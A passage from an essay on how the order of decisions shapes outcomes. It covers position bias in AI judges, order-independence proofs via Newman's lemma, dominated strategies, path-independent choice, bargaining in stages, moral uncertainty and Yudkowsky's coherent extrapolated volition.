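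A judge that favours the first answer on easy questions and the second on hard ones may show no overall position bias, even though every swap changes its verdict. Norman and colleagues therefore also report the *flip rate*, the share of pairs on which swapping the answers changes the verdict. Among the 16 judges whose flip rate they tested, the median was 9% on a set of ordinary chatbot answers and 17% on a harder set where one answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% to 25%. The higher rates on the harder set resemble the results of the experiments on people, where order had most effect on weakly held verdicts. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on the harder set. The researchers had also turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offer it, and those models might do better with it on.

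Flip rates depend on the task and on whether a judge may call a tie. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports rates from 24% to 53% for four judges that had to choose between two summaries. When ties are allowed, the paper distinguishes two kinds of inconsistency, which correspond roughly to List's strong and weak path dependence. A judge may prefer a different summary after the order is swapped, or it may prefer one summary in one order and call a tie in the other. The paper counts a judge as consistent if it calls a tie in both orders. That seems right for a single pair, but a judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect consistency score.

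When a judge also rates how much better one answer is, running it once in each order is enough to estimate how much of its verdict comes from position. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores verdicts from +2, if the first answer is much better, to −2, if the second is. Let *q* be the judge's real preference for an answer and *b* its bias towards the first position. The score is *q* + *b* when that answer comes first and −*q* + *b* when it comes second, so half the difference between the scores is *q* and half their sum is *b*. If a judge gives +2 when the answer comes first and 0 when it comes second, *q* and *b* are both 1, which means it has a mild preference for the answer and an equally strong bias towards the first position. These estimates are less reliable near the ends of the scale, because scores can't go above +2 or below −2.

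Separating position bias from sensitivity to quality matters because a biased judge may still be able to tell good answers from bad ones. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a judge that chose the first answer in more than 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs. A statistical model that ignored position ranked it 17th of 18 judges for sensitivity to quality. In a worked example, ignoring a position bias made a judge look only about half as sensitive as it was.

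Swapping two answers is a narrow test, since reconciliation usually takes many steps. Li and Ding (2026) came closer to testing a many-step process in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*. They had three AI judges accept or reject 30 research proposals in a single conversation, so that each judge could see its earlier verdicts, and repeated this with 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the judges, accepted 73.0% of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

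Up to 3.4 points of this 6.4-point gap could appear even if order made no difference, because each proposal comes up only once per conversation, so the proposals remaining after a rejection are slightly better on average. But when Li and Ding fitted a model that accounts for the quality of each proposal, an acceptance still made another acceptance less likely for all three judges. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the effect reached back three proposals.

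A tester can also miss order effects by trying the wrong orders. Testers commonly rotate the list, moving the first item to the end each time, so that every item appears once in every position. Suppose a judge picks A if the answers run A, B, C around a circle and picks C if they run the other way. The rotations ABC, BCA and CAB all run the same way, so the judge picks A every time and seems unaffected by order. Testing CBA as well would reveal the effect, because the judge would then pick C.

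Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, prove that rotation always misses effects of this kind, which they call precedence cycles. They also measured how much it misses, using seven models and multiple-choice questions with six options. Rotating the options detected 86% to 95% of the variation due to order. Using the same number of orders, but including the reverse of each one, detected 91% to 98%. Rotation is therefore a decent test in practice, but repeating the same rotations will never detect the remaining variation.

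Ready-made tools differ in whether they test order. *BabelJudge* (2026) shows each item in both orders and combines accuracy, consistency and position bias into one score. For a small Qwen model, accuracy stayed above 66% in all four languages tested, but in Swahili the combined score fell to 0.55, below the 0.65 the paper recommends for deployment. The weights in that score are a matter of judgment, so the separate measures are more informative. The Judge Reliability Harness, a free tool from the RAND Corporation, checks whether a judge's grades stay consistent under repetition, paraphrasing and changes of layout. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes no tests that change the order, so a judge could pass them all and still depend on it.

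*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks models which of two wrongs is worse, presents each pair in both orders, and checks whether the answers form a consistent ranking. This suggests a shortcut for testing procedures that eliminate options by comparing two at a time. Ten options form 45 pairs, so if the verdict on each pair is stable, a tester can check those 45 verdicts for cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) instead of running the procedure in millions of orders.

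### Proving that order can't matter

Testing can rule out dependence on order only if it covers every order. If the procedure has exact rules, a proof can rule it out without trying them all. The main tools for such proofs come from rewriting theory, the part of computer science that studies how to transform expressions step by step. A procedure is *confluent* if any two sequences of steps from the same state, however long, can be continued until they reach the same state again. For example, someone working out (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) can start with either bracket and will get 21.

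Checking every pair of routes would be as much work as trying every order. In 1942 the British mathematician Max Newman found a condition that is usually much easier to check. *Newman's lemma* says that each starting position has exactly one endpoint if:

- every run eventually ends, and
- whenever two different steps are possible from the same position, their results can be rejoined, perhaps after several more steps.

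*Direct Proofs of Order Independence* (Apt, 2010) gives a short proof. A position is ambiguous if it can lead to two different endpoints. If a position is ambiguous, there is a route from it to each of two endpoints. By the second condition, the positions after the first step of each route can be rejoined, and some route leads from the place where they meet to an endpoint. That endpoint must differ from at least one of the original two, so at least one of the two positions can also lead to two different endpoints and is ambiguous. Every ambiguous position can therefore lead in one step to another ambiguous position, and a run could go on through them forever. But the first condition requires every run to end, so no position can be ambiguous.

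Newman's lemma applies only if every sequence of steps must eventually end, a condition that is easy to overlook. Suppose a woman is wavering between two jobs. While she leans towards one, she can either accept it or start leaning towards the other. These two steps can still lead to the same job, because if she changes her leaning, she can change it back and then accept. Yet she may end up with either job. The lemma doesn't apply, because she could waver forever.

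The man with the suit meets the first condition, since he stops after three decisions. His position at any time is the set of decisions he has made.

| Accepted so far | Two possible next steps | Can they be rejoined? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Accept (a), or accept (b) | Yes, by accepting the other one next |
| (a) | Accept (b), or accept (c) | No, because accepting (b) forces him to reject (c), and accepting (c) forces him to reject (b) |

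The same happens whichever claims he starts with. The first decision never makes a lasting difference, because he can still take up the other claim next and reach the same position. The proof fails at the second decision, where taking up either of the two remaining claims rules out the other.

This saves a great deal of work for longer lists. With ten conflicts, there are 45 pairs that the person could be considering next and, for each pair, 256 possible sets of other conflicts she might already have settled. If the order in which she settled those has made no difference so far, there are 11,520 cases to check instead of 3,628,800 orders. If, in every case, starting with either conflict in the pair can still lead to the same result, then all orders produce the same final outcome, and an agenda setter cannot change it by choosing the order.

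But the proof is only as reliable as the description of the procedure. A novel that makes the man warmer towards strangers changes how he will respond to the next claim, so a description of his position would have to include his outlook as well as his decisions. Nobody can describe an outlook precisely enough for a proof. Proofs are therefore more useful for voting rules and computer programs than for people.

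### Dominated strategies

Game theorists have used Newman's lemma to study the removal of dominated strategies from a game. A strategy is *strictly dominated* if another strategy is better for the player whatever everyone else does. It is *weakly dominated* if another strategy is never worse and sometimes better. Removing one dominated strategy may make others dominated, so players can simplify a game by removing them one after another. *On the order of eliminating dominated strategies* (Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel, 1990) points out that different orders can leave different games, and gives conditions under which the order doesn't matter. In finite games, one such condition is that the players remove only strictly dominated strategies.

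Weak dominance is different. Suppose Rosa chooses a row of the table below and Carl chooses a column. Each cell gives Rosa's payoff first, then Carl's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

For Rosa, Middle weakly dominates both Top and Bottom. If she removes Top first, Right weakly dominates Left for Carl, so he removes Left and Rosa gets 2. If she removes Bottom first, Left weakly dominates Right for Carl, so he removes Right and Rosa gets 1. If she removes both at once, Carl gets 1 whatever he does, so he has no reason to remove either column.

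As with the suit, order starts to matter at the second step. Once Top is gone, either Rosa can remove Bottom or Carl can remove Left. If Carl removes Left first, Middle and Bottom give Rosa the same payoff, so she no longer has a reason to remove Bottom. If Rosa removes Bottom first, Carl no longer has a reason to remove Left.

Apt turns this into a general test. He calls a kind of dominance *hereditary* if a strategy that is dominated before a removal, and survives it, is still dominated afterwards. Using Newman's lemma, he proves that order never matters in a finite game if the dominance is hereditary. Strict dominance is hereditary. If one of Rosa's strategies is strictly dominated, it stays dominated when some of Carl's are removed, because the better strategy still beats it against everything Carl has left. If Rosa removes the better strategy, a third one must beat it, and the third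 beats the original too. The third may also be removed, but in a finite game this chain ends at a strategy that she keeps.

Apt (2004) notes in *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures* that finiteness matters here. Suppose a player can name any whole number and win that many dollars. Every number is strictly dominated by a larger one, so if she may remove any dominated numbers in a single step, she could keep only 7 or only 12.

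In some games, the order in which weakly dominated strategies are removed doesn't matter. Apt describes a result by Leslie Marx and Jeroen Swinkels for games in which, whenever a player is indifferent between two of his strategies, everyone else is too. Different orders then lead to games that differ at most in the names of strategies and in duplicates with identical payoffs. Carl and Rosa's game doesn't meet this condition. If Rosa plays Middle, Carl gets 1 from either column, but his choice decides whether she gets 1 or 2.

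Apt's idea also suggests asking whether settling one conflict between a person's values could remove her reason for settling another as she otherwise would. It did for the man with the suit, who was free to accept (b) until he accepted (c). If it could, working out every outcome that different orders could produce may be hard. In *The complexity of eliminating dominated strategies*, Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel show that some yes-or-no questions about removing strategies one after another are NP-complete, so no known method answers them quickly in every case. Their results suggest that such questions are easy to answer for strict dominance but hard for weak dominance. Someone faced with a procedure of the harder kind may have to go back to sampling orders, even when its rules are completely explicit.

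## What limits dependence on order, and what does each remedy give up?

A court can limit the influence of order by settling the premises of a verdict before the verdict itself, but this works only where people agree on which questions depend on which. If a committee's preferences are single-peaked, the order of its votes does no harm. Otherwise, reducing the influence of order requires changing the procedure, and List's impossibility result suggests that the change will mean giving something up.

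### Rules that order can't affect

Charles Plott, the economist from the flying club, stated the standard requirement in 1973. Let *f*(S) be the options that a rule chooses from a set S. The rule has *path independence* if, for any two sets S and T,

*f*(S ∪ T) = *f*(*f*(S) ∪ *f*(T)),

where S ∪ T contains everything in either set. Choosing from each part and then from the winners must give the same result as choosing from everything at once. Suppose a hiring panel has a fixed ranking of applicants and always shortlists the best two. It can pick two from the morning's interviews and two from the afternoon's, then the best two of those four, and it will have the best two of the day.

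Pairwise majority voting fails this test in the three-voter committee, where the option that enters last always wins.

In *Mathematics of Plott choice functions*, Danilov and Koshevoy describe the rules whose results don't depend on order. A rule that always picks exactly one option must pick the highest available option on some fixed ranking. A rule that always picks at least one option, but can pick several, must give the same result as picking the highest available option on each of one or more fixed rankings.

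This leaves less room than one might hope. Take the woman who compares jobs A, B and C on three criteria, and give her a fourth offer, D:

- Pay: A, D, B, C
- Interest: B, D, C, A
- Location: C, D, A, B

If she keeps every job that ranks first on at least one criterion, she will keep A, B and C whatever order the offers arrive in. But she still has to choose between those three, and she has thrown out D, which is better than each of them on two of the three criteria. She could instead discard a job only when another is better on every criterion. That rule is also path-independent, but she would keep all four jobs.

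A group that wants a single winner faces a harder problem. To be path-independent it must choose from a ranking, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that groups have trouble getting one. With three or more options, a method can't do all of the following unless it makes one person a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's:

- turn every combination of individual rankings into a group ranking
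- rank one option above another whenever everyone does
- rank each pair of options using only people's preferences between those two

The group could leave some options tied or unranked, so that several can win. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (Holliday and Kelley, 2021) explains why this doesn't help much, citing a 1977 result by Blau and Deb. The result covers groups that still judge each pair separately, have no cycles, treat all options alike, and never count extra support against an option. If such a group has at least as many options as voters, some voter has a veto, meaning that the group can't rank *y* above *x* when that voter ranks *x* above *y*. If the rule also treats all voters alike, everyone has a veto, so the group can rank one option above another only when nobody disagrees.

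Larger groups can prevent cycles with a high threshold. With *n* options, one must get more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of the votes to beat another, which means more than two-thirds for three options and more than 90% for ten. Holliday and Kelley consider this impractically high for many elections. Order can still matter a little. Suppose 70% of voters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and they split evenly between A and C. If the committee compares all three, only A is unbeaten. But if it first drops B for losing to A, nothing left beats C, so A and C both survive.

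Holliday and Kelley would rather give up Arrow's condition that a group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two. They compare two groups of three voters. In the first, two voters rank the options A, B, C and the third ranks them B, A, C, so it seems reasonable for the group to rank A above B. In the second, the committee, A also beats B by two votes to one. But if that margin were enough in the committee, B would also rank above C, and C above A, which would make the ranking circular. So whether a given lead is big enough depends on how voters rank the other options too.

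Some rules that work this way produce a consistent ranking without a dictator or vetoes. One of them, Ranked Pairs, accepts the largest majority first, then the next largest, and so on, skipping any that would complete a cycle. This is List's priority to the past, except that the sizes of the majorities, rather than the chair, set the order. If majorities are equal, as all three are in the committee, the rule needs a tie-breaker. Because a third option can affect how A and B rank against each other, someone who can't change the order of the votes may still be able to change the result by nominating another option.

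### The closest consistent answer

A group can also settle everything at once by choosing the consistent ranking, or set of judgments, that is closest to what its members submitted. Suppose the contract case has seven judges instead of three. Three share judge 1's view that the contract was valid, the defendant broke it and she is liable. Two share judge 2's view that she didn't break it, and two share judge 3's view that it was never valid. The table shows how many of the judges' answers each possible ruling would contradict.

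| Ruling | Three like judge 1 | Two like judge 2 | Two like judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, broken, liable | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Valid, not broken, not liable | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Not valid, broken, not liable | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Not valid, not broken, not liable | 9 | 2 | 2 | 13 |

The defendant is liable whatever order the court takes the questions in. The ruling keeps the judges' findings on validity and breach, which were both five to two, and overrides their four-to-three vote against liability.

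The order of the questions doesn't affect this result, but adding questions can. Suppose the court also lists damages, interest and costs as separate questions, and the defendant owes each of them if and only if she is liable. Holding her liable now contradicts 20 answers, while each of the two rulings in the middle rows contradicts only 19, so she wins even though no judge has changed their mind.

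With the original three judges, three rulings tie for the fewest contradictions, with four each. These are the same three rulings that different orders produced, and the court still has to choose among them. Finding the closest ranking can also be slow, because the problem is NP-hard and no known method is fast in every large case.

George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, look for common ground instead of the closest answer. When people's statements conflict, a *middle ground* is a consistent set of statements. Each statement in the set must follow from what at least one person said and be compatible with each individual statement anyone made. The set must also contain as much as possible. People may have several middle grounds or none.

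A hiring example shows roughly how they prove that there can be several middle grounds. Suppose people compare candidates on the quality they consider most important, and look at the next one only to break a tie. Two members of a committee disagree about candidates with a single strength each. One prefers a good teacher to a good researcher and a good linguist to a good programmer, and the other has the opposite preferences. The first member's views imply that a teacher who is also a linguist is better than a researcher who is also a programmer. This conclusion is compatible with either of the second member's preferences taken alone, because someone could value research above teaching but languages above everything. It can therefore go into a middle ground. The opposite conclusion can go into one for the same reason, but no middle ground can contain both, so each one matches one member's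 view on this comparison.

There is no middle ground if one member thinks a good teacher is at least as good as someone who is good at both teaching and research, and the other thinks a good researcher is. In the model, only teaching matters to the first member and only research to the second, so everything that follows from either view contradicts the other.

Finding out whether a middle ground exists can be much easier than building one. When people compare one quality at a time, George and Ozaki need to check only two statements per quality to find out whether one exists, or 40 for 20 qualities. Their method for building one goes through every possible comparison, about two trillion statements for 20 yes-or-no qualities. They leave open whether a fast method exists. If people can also add several qualities together before comparing, even checking whether a list of preferences is consistent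 is NP-complete.

### Bargains that ignore the stages

People often settle conflicts by bargaining, which can also happen in stages. Suppose two sisters, Maya and Nora, inherit some furniture and tools. On the first day they discuss only the furniture, which is worth $8,000 to Maya and $2,000 to Nora. On the second day a buyer offers $20,000 for everything, and they must agree how to split the money. If they can't, the first day's agreement stands.

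The best-known rule for bargains comes from the mathematician John Nash. It picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their fallback. On the first day, Maya gets a share *s* of the furniture, so the product is proportional to 8*s* × 2(1 − *s*), which is largest when *s* is one half. Half the furniture is worth $4,000 to Maya and $1,000 to Nora. The sale adds $15,000, which the rule splits evenly, so Maya ends up with $11,500 and Nora with $8,500. If they had started with the tools, which are worth $2,000 to Maya and $8,000 to Nora, Maya would have ended up with $8,500 and Nora with $11,500.

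| First discussion | Nash's rule: Maya, Nora | Equal gains: Maya, Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | $10,000, $10,000 | $10,000, $10,000 |
| Furniture | $11,500, $8,500 | $10,000, $10,000 |
| Tools | $8,500, $11,500 | $10,000, $10,000 |

The right-hand column uses a rule that gives both sisters equal gains at every stage. On the first day, Maya gets a fifth of the furniture and Nora gets the rest, so each gains $1,600. Each then gains $8,400 from the sale.

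Suppose the parties first reach an agreement from a smaller set of possibilities, then use it as their fallback when they bargain over the full set (O'Neill, Samet and colleagues, 2004, *Bargaining with an agenda*). Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, requires the final agreement to be the same whichever smaller set they start with. The only rules that satisfy this condition and some other standard ones are *proportional* rules, under which the parties' gains always have the same ratio, such as one to one or two to one.

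The equal-gains rule requires someone to compare what the gains mean to different people. Nash's rule doesn't. If every dollar mattered twice as much to Maya, giving her half the furniture would still maximize the product of the sisters' gains, but under equal gains her share would fall from a fifth to a ninth. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Rachmilevitch (2012) describes a division at the core of bargaining theory between rules in which the numbers for people's gains have meaning only on each person's own scale and rules in which they measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay. The sisters can at least compare dollars, but someone torn between loyalty and forgiveness has no common unit for comparing the two.

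Equal gains can also produce a poor arrangement if the talks stop early. If the buyer withdraws, Nora keeps four-fifths of the furniture, although Maya wants it far more.

*Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* shows that a weaker version of the condition still singles out the proportional rules if the agreement changes smoothly with what is feasible. Maximizing the parties' total gains while leaving nobody below their fallback also meets the weaker version, but requires the same comparisons between the parties' gains.

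O'Neill and colleagues avoid comparing one party's gains with another's by letting the set of possible agreements grow gradually. At each tiny step, the parties apply Nash's rule, with their latest agreement as the fallback. In the limit, their gains depend only on how much one party must give up at that moment for the other to gain a little, so the scales used to measure each party's gains don't matter. Several other bargaining rules lead to the same path. But the result can still depend on which issues come up first. The parties can pause and restart along a given agenda without changing the result, while Kalai's condition keeps it the same whatever first stage they choose.

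### One bargain or several

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply Nash's rule to a person who doesn't know which moral theory is true. The theories take the place of the parties, though the bargaining is only a metaphor. The person chooses the act *a* that maximizes the product of

(*u*ᵢ(*a*) − *d*ᵢ)^*p*ᵢ

over all the theories, where *u*ᵢ(*a*) is how good the act is according to theory *i*, *d*ᵢ is the score of the fallback, and *p*ᵢ is her confidence in the theory.

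In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She is equally confident in utilitarianism and commonsense morality, under which her options score as follows.

| Choice | Utilitarianism | Commonsense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
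| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If she treats the two decisions as separate bargains, the rule requires a coin toss for each. Her expected score is then zero on both theories, and she has a one-in-four chance of ending up in the third row, which is terrible on both. If she treats them as a single bargain, with each theory's fallback set at its worst score among the undominated rows, the rule selects the second row, which scores highly on both theories. Bundling the decisions lets her follow each theory on the decision where it has more at stake.

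This suggests bundling all decisions together, but nobody can treat a lifetime's decisions as one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore consider it a problem that the answer depends on how Jenny groups her decisions. If the scores in the table are comparable, she could instead weight them by her confidence and add them up. Killing scores one point higher than not killing under utilitarianism and 19 points lower under commonsense morality. Donating to reduce extinction risk scores 19 points higher than the alternative under utilitarianism and one point lower under commonsense morality. She then chooses the second row whether she takes the decisions together or separately.

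Adding up the scores that moral theories give to options requires a common scale for the theories, much as Kalai's rules require one for people. One proposal is to rescale the theories so that their scores are equally spread out, but the spread depends on the set of options. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of adding, but in the published version of the paper they call it an open question which is better.

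### Drawing lots and averaging

If a committee draws its agenda by lot, the chair can no longer use the order to steer the vote. In the three-voter committee, each option then wins a third of the time. But people can still influence the result by adding options. Suppose someone nominates D, a near copy of C that every voter ranks just below C. If everyone votes honestly, B wins under 10 of the 24 possible orders, A and C under six each, and D under two. B's chance rises from 33% to 42%, while A's and C's each fall to 25%, so B's supporters have good reason to nominate D.

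The result of any single draw is still arbitrary, and people seem to care about this. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who can't decide whether to give his charitable budget to fighting poverty or to helping animals. If he is equally confident in the moral theories behind each cause, Nash's rule rates splitting the money evenly and tossing a coin to decide which cause gets all of it as equally good. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy to toss a coin. If thousands of donors like James each tossed a coin, each cause would get about half the money. Lotteries are therefore easier to accept for small decisions that many people make than for a single large one.

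Averaging combines results from many orders. Broukhim and colleagues balanced the order in which people rated pairs of chatbot answers, so the second answer's 2.6-point advantage should largely cancel out in the average. Their raters came close to good agreement only when about nine people rated each answer. Nine people can't be split evenly between two orders, but a five-to-four split leaves an advantage of only about 0.3 points.

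Yes-or-no judgments are harder to average. The man with the suit accepts each of his three claims in four of the six orders. If he goes by the majority of orders, he will accept all three, which restores the original contradiction. He could instead be two-thirds confident in each claim, which is consistent, but he would still have to decide whether to buy the suit.

### Acting only where orders agree

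A more cautious person might accept only the claims that survive in every order, but none of the man's three claims does. Under priority to the past, no claim involved in a conflict will, because he might consider it last, after accepting the other claims that together rule it out. Only claims that were never part of a conflict survive in every order.

Slightly relaxing the requirement that a claim survive in every order can lead to contradictions. Suppose ten claims can't all be true but any nine can. Someone who considers them one at a time, keeping each claim that is consistent with those already accepted, rejects only the last, so each claim survives in 90% of orders. A rule that accepted whatever survives in at least 90% of orders would accept all ten.

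He can do better by looking for acts that every endpoint permits instead of claims that every endpoint shares. At all three of his endpoints, he may save the drowning child and may send his money abroad. If he does both, he does nothing that another order would have led him to condemn. But he is then living by his most demanding endpoint in practice, even if only a third of the orders lead to it. A court can't use this approach, because one ruling requires it to make the defendant pay and the others forbid it.

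Yudkowsky is similarly cautious in his proposal for CEV. The AI would act where people's idealized wishes show *coherence*, which he defines as strong agreement among many people whose wishes on the matter are consistent and predictable, without strong disagreement from others. A weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should, rather than guess, leave the question pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

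If idealized wishes depend heavily on an unpredictable order, such an AI may have little to act on. It might establish that almost everyone wants to prevent a deadly epidemic, but find no stable answer about how much the rich owe the poor. Stopping there is safer than guessing, but it isn't neutral, because the man keeps his money and the distant child goes without it while the question stays open. Such rules are also hard to replace because, as Yudkowsky observed, people would first have to compromise on how to get rid of compromise.

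### Keeping early steps reversible

People can also act before they agree, as long as they can change course later. A council might try a traffic scheme for a year, so that a decision it happened to take early doesn't bind it for decades. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to avoid irreversible steps at the start, partly because rules are often easier to add later than to remove.

Reversibility helps only if the process eventually settles. Suppose the three-voter committee can vote every month to replace its current choice with whatever beats it. It will move from C to B, from B to A, and from A back to C, with each option in force a third of the time. This rotation would be reasonable for choosing where to have lunch, but expensive for a flying club buying aircraft. The committee could agree to stop on a fixed date, but whoever set the date could then choose the winner.

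Frequent changes also hurt people who have made plans around earlier decisions, and some steps can't be undone. A person can try to leave irreversible steps until she has thought about everything else, but she can't always wait. For example, the man can put off buying a suit for as long as he likes, but he has to decide about the pond within a minute or two.

### Showing people the other order

A researcher could also let a person decide what to do about the effect of order on her answers. After she has judged Switch and then Push, the researcher shows her how she would probably have judged them in the opposite order and asks which answers she wants to keep. This treats the difference between the two orders as one more conflict for her to resolve. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants resolved most, but not all, of the conflicts they saw among their choices.

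A researcher rarely knows how a particular person would have answered if the cases had come in the other order. The researcher can report how other people answered, but order may not have affected most of them, and it may not have affected this person either. Someone with an accurate simulation of the person could tell them more, and could show them the results of many orders instead of two. For a few trolley cases, the researcher could ask the person again months later in the other order, but nobody can repeat a lifetime of reflection in a different order.

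The two sets of answers must also appear in some order, so a careful researcher would show half of the participants their own answers first and the other half the alternative first. If the two groups differed in which answers they chose to keep, order would be affecting this choice too. If they made the same choices, this would be better evidence of stable values than the trolley experiments provide, because the participants would have seen what both orders led to.

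Even then, some people may have no further preference to guide them. A philosopher who approved of flipping the switch might learn that she would have condemned it if she had read about the man with the backpack first, and not know which verdict she would rather keep.
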